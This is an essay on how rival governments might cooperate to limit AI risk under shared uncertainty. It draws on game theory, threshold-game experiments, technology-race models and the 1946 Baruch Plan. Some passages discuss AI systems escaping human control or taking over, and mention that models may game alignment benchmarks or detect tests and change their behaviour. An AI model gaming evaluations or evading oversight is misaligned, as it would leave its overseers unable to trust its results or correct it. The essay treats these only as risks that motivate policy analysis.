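# International cooperation on AI risk under shared uncertainty, compared with arms control

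## Two kinds of uncertainty when rivals build a dangerous technology

International cooperation on AI risk is the attempt by governments competing in artificial intelligence to agree on limits to it, because a disaster caused by one could harm them all. The disaster that researchers discuss most is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Proposals range from joint safety research to a pause in building frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Any serious agreement would need the United States and China, which are competing to build these models. Neither government knows how likely a disaster is, or how capable a model must be to cause one.

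Rivals have previously limited technologies they feared. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear weapons, and nearly every country joined in phasing out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The closest precedent for AI is arms control, which the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. The economist Gan (2026) uses their definition in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of AI pauses. It doesn't require the parties to like each other, or even to want peace very much, and governments have often bargained for advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* gives the example of the naval treaties between the world wars, which the United States and Britain used to impose on Japan a ratio of ten to six in naval strength.

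A government that wants only to be safe can still start an arms race. When it buys weapons to defend itself, its neighbour sees that they could also be used to attack and buys more of its own, leaving both less secure. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. It is worst when the technology favours the attacker, because each side then gains by striking first and knows that the other does too. Schelling, Halperin and Hedley Bull therefore wanted treaties to restrict weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, not necessarily to shrink arsenals overall. Gan describes a similar problem in AI, where each government fears that if it restrains its own companies, it may lose the lead to a foreign programme.

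Because no court or police force can make states keep a promise, a treaty between them has to be a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party prefers to keep. Economists developed the idea mainly for environmental treaties. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, gives the usual test, which is that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Large treaties tend to fail it because a country can stay out and still enjoy the cleaner air. Some economists' models produce larger treaties by assuming that the whole agreement lapses if one member leaves. Kolstad doubts that threat because the remaining members would probably carry on as best they could. The threat is much more credible between two rivals, because when one leaves, the other has no agreement left to keep.

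### Not knowing the danger and not knowing the rival

Parties to such an agreement may be uncertain about each other or about the technology. The political scientist Keisuke Iida distinguished the two in 1993, in work that Kolstad summarises. Strategic uncertainty is one party's ignorance of another's aims, capabilities or hidden actions. Model uncertainty, Iida's term, is about features of the world that no party knows and that will determine every party's payoffs once they become known. A plainer name for it is shared uncertainty, since all the parties have it.

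A rival knows how many missiles it has, so another country could learn the number if the rival disclosed it, or could count the missiles by satellite. Spies and inspectors can't find out how likely an advanced AI system is to escape control, because nobody knows. Countries can learn that only through research or from a system actually escaping.

Strategic uncertainty is also partly deliberate. In the models in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, two states start with no secrets from each other, invest in military capacity, and then bargain in a crisis. Each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war.

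Rivals may share uncertainty about how likely a catastrophe is, what level of activity would trigger it (threshold uncertainty, which experimenters have studied with groups playing for money), or how bad it would be (impact uncertainty). They may also not know which of them would gain from a limit. Some theorists think this "veil of uncertainty" makes agreement easier.

Disagreement is a different problem, in which the parties hold different beliefs about the same danger. Each may be sure of its own view and know exactly what the other thinks. Kolstad reports two pieces of evidence that disagreement does harm. Richard Cooper, who studied the history of treaties against communicable diseases, concluded in 1989 that countries that disagree about how actions lead to outcomes are unlikely to cooperate until the uncertainty shrinks. In 1988, Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett used ten econometric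 models of the world economy to work out what happens when governments negotiate with the wrong one. They found that the resulting bargain could leave the governments considerably worse off than no bargain.

AI presents all three problems, and the disagreement is the most public. In August 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (their pursuit of goals that nobody intended) as low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claim in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Three weeks later Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training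 AI on people's ratings of its answers, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Interviewed by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead without precautions that slowed them down. METR and Christiano can both be right, because METR was judging models that existed in July 2026 and Christiano was forecasting models that do not exist yet. Much of the difference between calm and alarmed assessments comes from guesses about how fast capabilities will grow.

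It has to be a guess because the rivals share a more basic uncertainty. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught a model to game them. Models can also notice a test and adjust to it. Christiano raised this problem in another of his Toronto lectures, which Gibbs (2026) covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

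With extensive access to Anthropic's private data, METR also examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This is close to a pure case of shared uncertainty, because both organisations had looked at the same facts and openness between them did not settle what those facts meant.

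The same episode also involves strategic uncertainty. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. If a company withholds this much from its competitors at home, a foreign government presumably has to guess at much more.

### A race with a chance of catastrophe

A simple game with invented payoffs illustrates how these two kinds of uncertainty interact. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. If at least one country races, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe that lowers both countries' payoffs by 10, so each country's expected payoff falls by 10*p*.

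| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Expected payoff to the country | If *p* = 5% | If *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Restrain | 4 − 10*p* | 3.5 | 2 |
| Race | Race | 1 − 10*p* | 0.5 | −1 |
| Restrain | Race | −10*p* | −0.5 | −2 |

If the rival races, racing beats restraint by 1 at every value of *p*, because restraint would not remove the risk of catastrophe that the rival has already created for both countries. Fear of the catastrophe therefore never makes it worthwhile to stop alone in this game.

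If the rival restrains itself, racing is worth 4 − 10*p* and restraint is worth 3, so racing is better only when *p* is below 10%. Below 10%, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to joint racing. Above 10%, each country does best to restrain itself if it expects the other to do so, and to race otherwise. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

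The 10% threshold comes from dividing what a country gains by racing alone (4 − 3 = 1) by the size of the loss (10). It matches Christiano's figure for the coming year only by coincidence. If the loss were 100, the threshold would fall to 1%, so uncertainty about the impact can matter as much as uncertainty about the probability. Two governments that agree on the probability of disaster may still face different games because one thinks the disaster would be worse.

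Shared uncertainty about *p* does not by itself rule out cooperation here. If both countries think *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, and both care only about average payoffs, they act as if it were 20%, which puts them in a stag hunt. If they learned that the true figure was 1%, they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

Even in the stag hunt, the countries may end up racing. A country that holds back loses 1 whatever its rival does, and it saves 10*p* only if the rival holds back too. Restraint is therefore worthwhile when 10 × *p* × *q* is greater than 1, where *q* is the probability the country gives to its rival's restraint. The greater the danger that both perceive, the less they have to trust each other. At a danger of 12%, *q* must be above about 83%, but at 20% it need only be above 50%, and at 50% above 20%. In Gan's much more detailed model of an AI pause, as in the stag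 hunt, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even where cooperation is possible, meaning that neither side can improve its situation by changing course alone.

Disagreement about *p* does more damage. Suppose A believes that *p* is 5%, B believes that it is 20%, and each knows the other's view. A expects 3.5 from racing alone and 3 from joint restraint, so it races. B would hold back if A did, but it knows that A will race, so it races too, expecting −1 instead of the −2 it would get from holding back alone. By their own estimates, A ends up with 0.5 and B with −1, when each could have had 3. The less worried country determines the outcome for both, even if it is not the better informed one.

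Two countries can also end up racing because each misjudges how dangerous the other thinks the technology is. If both privately put the danger at 20% but each thinks the other puts it at 5%, each expects the other to race and so races too. Their concern can't prevent this unless each knows about the other's concern and believes it is real.

New evidence could lead A to comply by moving its estimate past 10%. Two other changes could lead A to comply even if it still thinks B's fears are exaggerated. First, B could pay A to hold back. A transfer of 0.6, due only if both comply, gives A 3.6, compared with the 3.5 it expects from racing alone, and leaves B with 2.4 rather than 2. Second, B could become able to detect a race early enough to join it before A's head start matters. A could then no longer race alone, and would have to choose between 3 if both comply and 0.5 if both race.

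Games this simple leave out a lot. *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, published online by Cambridge University Press in 2009, objects that matrices with known payoffs leave no room for uncertainty or the need to learn. It also objects to treating cooperation as all-or-nothing, because this hides disputes over who gets what and the partial deals that negotiators accept. The numbers above are useful for sorting cases but would be a poor basis for predicting them.

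### Four questions for every case

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, asked under what circumstances states can bind themselves to mutually beneficial action, and how governments can change circumstances that hinder it. Four questions make that inquiry concrete enough to apply to a nuclear treaty, a ban on biological weapons or an AI pause.

The first question is what the parties knew about the probability and size of the danger, and whether they believed the same thing about it. The second is what each side stood to gain from cooperating, compared with racing and getting away with it. These gains can differ between the parties, as they did between Japan and the two powers that set its naval ratio, Britain and the United States, and a payment or a concession can change them.

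What could each side check, and could it do so in time to respond? Inspections that prove compliance may also reveal secrets, so a government may refuse them even when it means to comply. How much did each side trust the other? Trust here means the probability *q* that each side assigns to the other holding back. Good checks can partly replace trust, which matters most for actions that nobody can inspect.

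## When not knowing the danger helps or blocks agreement: models and experiments

In a 1985 book about how societies choose their basic rules, Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that ignorance can help people agree. Someone who can't tell whether a rule will help or hurt them tends to accept one that looks fair from any position. They called this ignorance the veil of uncertainty. In the 1990s Oran Young, a political scientist who studies environmental treaties, applied the idea to governments.

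Suppose a treaty between two countries would leave one of them better off by 5 and the other worse off by 3. If each thinks it is equally likely to be the winner or the loser, each expects to gain 1, and both sign. If they learn which one will lose before they sign, the loser refuses unless the winner compensates it.

Richard Cooper, by contrast, concluded from the history of disease treaties that countries rarely cooperate until the uncertainty shrinks. In 1851 twelve governments met in Paris for the first International Sanitary Conference, hoping to agree on quarantine rules for ships that might carry cholera, plague or yellow fever. They couldn't agree on how cholera spread. Some delegates thought travellers carried it and wanted quarantine. Others blamed foul air and dirty cities, and thought quarantine damaged trade without stopping the disease. Governments held five more conferences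 by 1885 without producing a treaty that lasted. Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium in 1883 and 1884, and in 1892 a conference in Venice adopted a lasting convention covering ships that passed through the Suez Canal. Broader conventions followed over the next eleven years.

This history is weaker evidence than it looks. The 1885 conference in Rome broke up without a treaty even though Koch attended, so his discovery wasn't enough by itself to produce agreement. Britain, which led the opposition to quarantine, had the largest merchant fleet, so its doubts about contagion suited its interests. Young and Cooper also describe different kinds of ignorance. Young's parties know that a treaty is worth having but not who will gain most from it. Many of Cooper's diplomats doubted that the treaty would work and knew what it would cost them.

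Even ignorance about who will gain can block a reform. Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, contrast Young's view with a result that Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik published in 1991 on trade policy. Suppose 100 workers vote on a reform that gives each winner 1 and takes 1 from each loser. Forty know they will win. Of the other sixty, twenty will win and forty will lose, but none of them knows which group they are in. The reform would benefit sixty people, but it fails because the sixty uncertain workers each expect to lose on average and vote against it. Treaties need consent rather than a majority, but there too the veil helps only if each party still expects to gain.

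### Treaties among countries that don't know their stakes

Economists have tested the veil mostly in models of environmental treaties, where countries first decide whether to join and then how much pollution to cut. The best-known result in its favour comes from a 1998 model by Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin. Three countries face the same costs of cutting pollution but benefit from cleaner air to different degrees. If they learn who benefits most before deciding whether to join, at most two of them join. If they have to decide before they find out, each expects the same benefit, all three join, and their total payoff is higher. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) examines what drives this result. Carsten Helm got a similar result in 1998 with a model of two countries and acid rain.

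In Na and Shin's model, the countries know the total benefit but not how it will be divided among them. Finus and Pintassilgo model the reverse case, in which every country benefits equally but none knows by how much. Three countries join whether or not they learn the amount first, but learning it first leaves them better off because they can match their emissions cuts to the actual damage.

They also found that payments between treaty members can remedy the harm that early knowledge sometimes does. Each member receives what it would have got by leaving, plus a share of whatever remains. This works only if the members together earn more than the sum of what each could get by leaving alone. With these payments, informed countries form treaties at least as large as those formed by uninformed countries. With nine or more countries, the informed treaties are larger, because bigger differences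 between members leave more to gain from dividing up the work efficiently.

For AI, this suggests treating two kinds of evidence differently. Research showing how dangerous advanced systems are, if both governments believe it, bears on how much they would both gain from an agreement, and should make one easier to reach or at least better designed. Evidence about which country is ahead bears on how those gains would be divided, and could lead a government that would otherwise have signed to want compensation.

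Kolstad modelled agreements between countries that share uncertainty about the stakes. In his model, γ is the damage that a country's pollution does to that country, divided by the cost of stopping. Because γ is below 1, no country stops alone, but a group of *n* countries gains by stopping together if *n* × γ is above 1. The stable treaty has the smallest number of members that meets this condition, because if any member leaves, the rest no longer gain by continuing.

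Suppose γ is equally likely to be 0.11 or 0.45. Ten countries would join a treaty if they knew γ was 0.11, and three would join if they knew it was 0.45, for an average of 6.5. If they don't know, they act on the average value, 0.28, and only four join. This is Kolstad's result that uncertainty by itself shrinks treaties.

The prospect of learning can push the number either way. If the same countries expect to discover γ after joining but before they start cutting, only a treaty of three is stable. A country is more tempted to stay out when it expects a smaller group to act anyway if the damage proves high. But if the chance of the high value is 10% instead of 50%, the prospect of learning makes a treaty of ten possible, compared with seven if they never learn. (A treaty of three remains stable too.)

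With only two countries, most of this complication disappears. Under Kolstad's condition, both join if the average γ is above one half, however wide the spread around it. If they expect to learn γ before they have to act, it's enough that the higher possible value is above one half, because they can sign now and restrain themselves only if the danger turns out to be large. This supports a conditional treaty on AI, in which both governments agree in advance what evidence would oblige them to stop. The argument depends on the evidence arriving before the catastrophe and on both sides reading it the same way.

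In all these models, the countries share the same beliefs and lack the same facts. Frankel and Rockett studied the harder case, in which governments disagree about how the economy works, and found that economic bargains based on the wrong model can be worse than none. Iida gives the example of one government that believes in Keynesian economics and another that believes in monetarism. In their 2009 review, Finus and Pintassilgo report that two other economists, Ghosh and Masson, thought this conclusion too gloomy because it judged decisions by the model that later proved correct, which no negotiator could have known. Finus and Pintassilgo still conclude that such a bargain can do harm, even judged by the beliefs the negotiators held at the time.

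### Four hundred students and a hidden threshold

Unlike the models, which all assume that governments calculate correctly, experiments show what people do. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play a game in 40 groups of ten, without telling them that it was about climate change.

Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Each student also had €20 that couldn't buy chips but could cover losses. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, a "catastrophe" occurred and every member lost about €15.

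Before buying chips, each student proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips. Everyone could see these proposals and pledges, but they weren't binding. Ten groups played each of the four versions of the game, which differed only in what the students knew. The threshold was either 150 chips or a random number between 100 and 200, and the loss was either €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20. A computerised spinning wheel set any random values after the students had bought their chips.

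| Version of the game | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss both known | 152 | 147 | 151 | 2 of 10 groups |
| Only the loss uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 | None of 10 groups |
| Only the threshold uncertain | 166 | 158 | 77 | Certain for 9 groups, 93% likely for 1 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | Certain for 7 groups, 80% to 91% likely for 3 |

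When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe. In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the students didn't know the threshold, catastrophe was certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely for the other four, and the wheel spin then resulted in catastrophe for all four. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

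If everyone in a group with an unknown threshold had bought all 20 chips, the group would have been safe and each member would have finished with €30, compared with about €16 on average if nobody bought any. But when only the threshold was uncertain, 30% of the students bought none, and a slightly larger share bought only the ten cheap ones.

Uncertainty also changed how the students used their pledges. With a known threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With an unknown threshold, they proposed higher targets, yet 75% to 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. In a questionnaire afterwards, students said they had made proposals to motivate the others.

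### Where cooperation breaks down

In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg worked out how much uncertainty about the threshold a group should be able to tolerate. Suppose nine of the ten players do their part, and the tenth can either bring the group to the top of the possible range, where it is certainly safe, or buy one expensive chip fewer. Buying one fewer saves €1 but forgoes the €0.05 the chip would have paid back, a net saving of €0.95. It also creates a small risk of catastrophe. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, that risk is 1/*R*, and the expected loss is €15/*R*.

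The player therefore buys the chip if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, so *R* can be at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. In general, the largest such *R* is X/(c − b), where X is the loss from a catastrophe, c is the cost of an expensive chip and b is what each chip returns to its buyer. If the range runs from 145 to 155, a missing chip costs the player €1.50 in expectation, so the player loses money by cheating. If it runs from 140 to 160, the expected cost falls to €0.75 and the player gains by cheating.

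The students behaved much as the formula predicts. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups bought enough chips to be certain of avoiding the catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160 or 135 to 165, no group avoided it. The share of students who kept their pledges fell from 80% to 55% to 46% as the range widened. Barrett and Dannenberg also report results for a known threshold and for a range of 100 to 200, but these match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same sessions, not a replication.

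The dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If the loss had been €95 instead of €15, the line would have moved out to 100 chips, and full cooperation would have been an equilibrium even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. The AI catastrophe under discussion could be far larger than anything a country would give up by restraining itself, so a government that took such a loss seriously might restrain itself despite enormous uncertainty about where the danger begins, provided that it expected its rival to do the same. However large the loss, zero contributions remain an equilibrium, as mutual racing does in the two-country game.

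Other laboratories have found weaker or more conditional effects. McBride (2009) found only limited support for a theory that wider uncertainty raises contributions when the prize is large and lowers them when it is small. Contributions did rise when players believed their own contribution would decide the outcome. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, threshold uncertainty did harm when the lowest contribution determined the result for everyone, but not when contributions were added together. AI restraint looks more like the lowest-contribution case, since a single country could undo everyone else's caution by building an uncontrollable system.

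Players in these games usually know how likely each possible threshold is. *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* describes experiments in which some players knew neither the threshold nor these odds, and cooperation suffered particularly badly as a result. AI negotiators are in this position, because nobody can give them a range of capabilities with agreed odds.

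### Ten rounds instead of one

Barrett and Dannenberg's students each made one purchase and could not respond to the others. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) divided 240 people into groups of six, which had ten rounds to contribute. Each player began with $40, could pay in $0, $2 or $4 per round, and saw what everyone else had paid. If the group missed the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money.

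Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe when they knew the threshold was $120. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, they had a 42% chance, which is much better than the near-certain failure in the one-round game. The two games differ in other ways, including the size of the loss, so repetition may not explain all of the improvement.

Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly received better information about the threshold. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 had no effect. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised contributions in the later rounds and increased the chance of avoiding disaster from 42% to 61%, but with only ten groups in each version, that increase was not statistically significant. Even then, most groups aimed for $120, the middle of the range, and so accepted a roughly even chance of disaster when an extra $2 from each player would have made them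 safe.

A warning may also show that the threshold is harder to avoid than people thought. In a later experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 people in groups of five and told some groups halfway through that they would probably need 150 tokens instead of 100. These groups contributed more, but only 28% of them reached 150 tokens after a rough warning and 36% after a precise one, compared with 28% of groups that had faced an uncertain threshold averaging 150 from the start. Even among groups that knew from the beginning that they needed exactly 150, which was three-quarters of all their money, only 64% reached it. Certainty helps less when avoiding the danger requires a larger sacrifice. An AI pause that a government could accept as a modest delay may fail once the evidence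 shows that a long one is needed, even if nobody disputes the evidence.

### Racing against a rival of unknown strength

Unlike competing governments, the players in all these games have nothing to gain from another's failure. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology, and asked whether knowing each other's strength helps them.

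Each state has some research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows it down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner puts the technology to use. With probability *s* it works, and otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η, which the model calls enmity, measures how bad it is to lose to this rival. Each state's expected payoff is

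*P* × *s* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − η) × *s*′

where *P* is its chance of winning and *s*′ is its rival's safety level. *P* depends on the gap in performance and on the race's decisiveness, *m*. When *m* is low, luck plays a large part. When *m* is high, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

Suppose two states know they are equally capable. Raising safety slightly increases a state's expected payoff at a rate of ½, its chance of winning. It also reduces that chance at a rate of *m*/4, and winning is worth η*s* more than losing, so the state loses *m*η*s*/4. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = 2/(*m*η), and the states choose full safety if that value exceeds 1. With *m* = 4 and η = 1, each state chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Halving the enmity brings both states to full safety.

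If one state has a lead of 1, it can spend as much as possible on safety and still match a rival that spends nothing, and it does. The laggard cuts its safety to about 0.32, but it wins only 22% of the time, and the overall risk of disaster falls to about 15%.

In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing states' capabilities lowers the risk if the gap between them is large and raises it if the race is close. Averaged over the possibilities, states are safer when both know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. Better information would have shown Einstein a large gap between the United States and Germany. He said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

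No one knows how decisive an AI race would be, and this uncertainty may discourage governments from racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* models a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, in which each government either pauses or accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. A leader that knows exactly what it takes to win may race with confidence, but uncertainty about the technology makes racing less attractive because neither side can be sure of winning.

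Secrecy looks more harmful once rivals can respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two AI firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of safety. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can hold back to let safety catch up, but they can't sustain an all-out race. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint becomes harder if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model may also apply to the United States and China.

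These findings about openness are compatible. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that see a rival speed up can punish it. Publishing capabilities could therefore be risky in a race without an agreement but help maintain an agreement that already exists.

### From students to two great powers

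The experiments are a poor guide to how likely an AI agreement is. Their success rates depend on prices and losses that the experimenters chose, and most versions of the games involved only ten groups. The participants were also students risking €15, while governments would be risking their security.

Some of the differences favour governments. With only two decisive parties, each knows that its own choice can make the agreement fail, and McBride found that people contribute more when they think their contribution is decisive. Governments also deal with each other for years, and Hurlstone and colleagues' groups, which played several rounds, did much better than groups that played only one. But their players saw every contribution as soon as someone made it. Governments can't observe work in a foreign laboratory so easily, and Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that much of the advantage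 of repeated dealings would disappear if they couldn't see what the other side was doing.

Other differences make agreement on AI harder than in the experiment. Every student would have been richer if the whole group had cooperated fully, and none could win anything by crossing the threshold first. In AI, the act that risks catastrophe may also bring a decisive advantage over a rival. The experimenters also told everyone the same odds, and nobody doubted that a catastrophe would follow if the group fell short. Governments that dispute whether AI can escape control at all lack the shared belief in the danger that Barrett and Dannenberg's players had from the start.

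People cooperate better when they know where the threshold for disaster lies than when they don't. This finding is the most likely to carry over to AI, because it is supported by the parties' incentives as well as by observed behaviour. Near a known threshold, each party can see that its own cheating would cause the disaster. When the threshold could be anywhere, one more step adds only a little risk for everyone, while the party that takes it keeps the whole gain.

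Negotiators could set a precise limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, even without knowing exactly where the danger begins. But exceeding the cap slightly would probably not cause a catastrophe, so fear of the technology would not make countries comply. For climate treaties, Barrett and Dannenberg propose adding a penalty that people control, such as trade restrictions. Between two AI rivals, the main penalty would be the other side's return to racing, which would deter only breaches that are discovered early.

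## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the failure to control atomic energy

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if the world put its nuclear industry under an international authority that could punish violators. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans should destroy their bombs first. The talks produced no agreement, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

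The American and Soviet governments understood the danger from atomic weapons better than anyone now understands the danger from AI, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that the bomb could destroy cities. They were much less sure how long the American lead would last and what it was worth.

### From a scientists' plan to an American offer

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how countries could jointly control atomic energy. The committee gave the job to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a government power company, chaired them, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of the ideas. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

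Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. If each country ran its own plants, inspectors would have to make sure nobody diverted material from them, and the consultants didn't think inspectors could do this. They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own every uranium mine and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations and do research under licence. The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if the scheme collapsed, no country would be left with all of them.

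Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain the plan's weak points in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for people thinking about AI. The consultants hoped to make reactor fuel useless for bombs by mixing in another isotope, but this technique, called denaturing, has never worked as intended. They also did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs or what would happen to the ones it had.

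President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and rewrote parts of the plan. He gave private companies a larger role in mining and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could veto. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could block Security Council sanctions, including sanctions against itself.

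Baruch justified this by how little time there would be to respond to a breach. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized one of the Authority's plants might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Other countries would have to act in that time, before the breach became decisive, and Baruch didn't want the Security Council to spend it arguing.

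Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its know-how only once the controls and punishments were in "effective operation".

### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a draft treaty that put disarmament first. It would have given countries three months to destroy their bombs and six months to pass laws punishing violations, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report in Papers Past.

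| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International controls, beginning with a survey of uranium | A ban on the bomb and the destruction of existing bombs |
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| Checking | Inspectors with free access | A committee under the Security Council |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | National laws, and Security Council sanctions subject to the veto |

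At first the Soviet side dismissed inspection. Gromyko told a private meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces this shift through Stalin's papers.

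In February 1947, Gromyko was still arguing that a full system of controls would take time to design and that the ban shouldn't wait for it (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947).

On 30 December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the Council never adopted the plan.

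### What neither side knew

Everyone agreed that the American monopoly would end, but they disagreed about when. Gromyko called a permanent monopoly an illusion, and Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants thought much the same. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran America's wartime science, had advised that other countries could catch up within four years. A later American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. It ended about three years after Baruch's speech.

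The estimate mattered because it determined how much a government would give up in a deal. A government that expects to lose its lead in three years gives up little by trading it for lasting controls, and much less than if it expected to keep the lead for ten.

American confidence rested largely on a guess about uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore and lacked the techniques to exploit it quickly. The United States was meanwhile secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade deposits. No government had complete information about the world's supply, which is partly why Baruch wanted an international survey so early.

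It was also unclear whether the bomb would decide a war or even help in negotiations. Some Americans called it "the winning weapon". Byrnes had expected it to strengthen his position with the Soviets in 1945 and found that it didn't. Stalin thought a larger army could offset it until he had his own bomb. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, argued in a letter to the president that once a rival could destroy America's cities, having ten times as many bombs would hardly help (Wallace, 1946, *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*).

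The American government didn't know how small its atomic arsenal was, even as its negotiators worked to protect it in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a military plan from January of that year that assumed 196 available bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were.

### Who goes first when only one side has the bomb

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to a uranium survey, and then to inspectors, while the United States went on making bombs. If the United States had withdrawn partway through, it would have kept its bombs and learned where the Soviet mines and plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Wallace raised the problem with Truman at the time, telling him that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and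 that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

The sequence the Soviet Union proposed was no better for the Americans. They would have had to destroy their bombs within three months, before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one. The United States could have built more bombs, since it would still have had the people who built the first ones, but it might not have known that it needed to.

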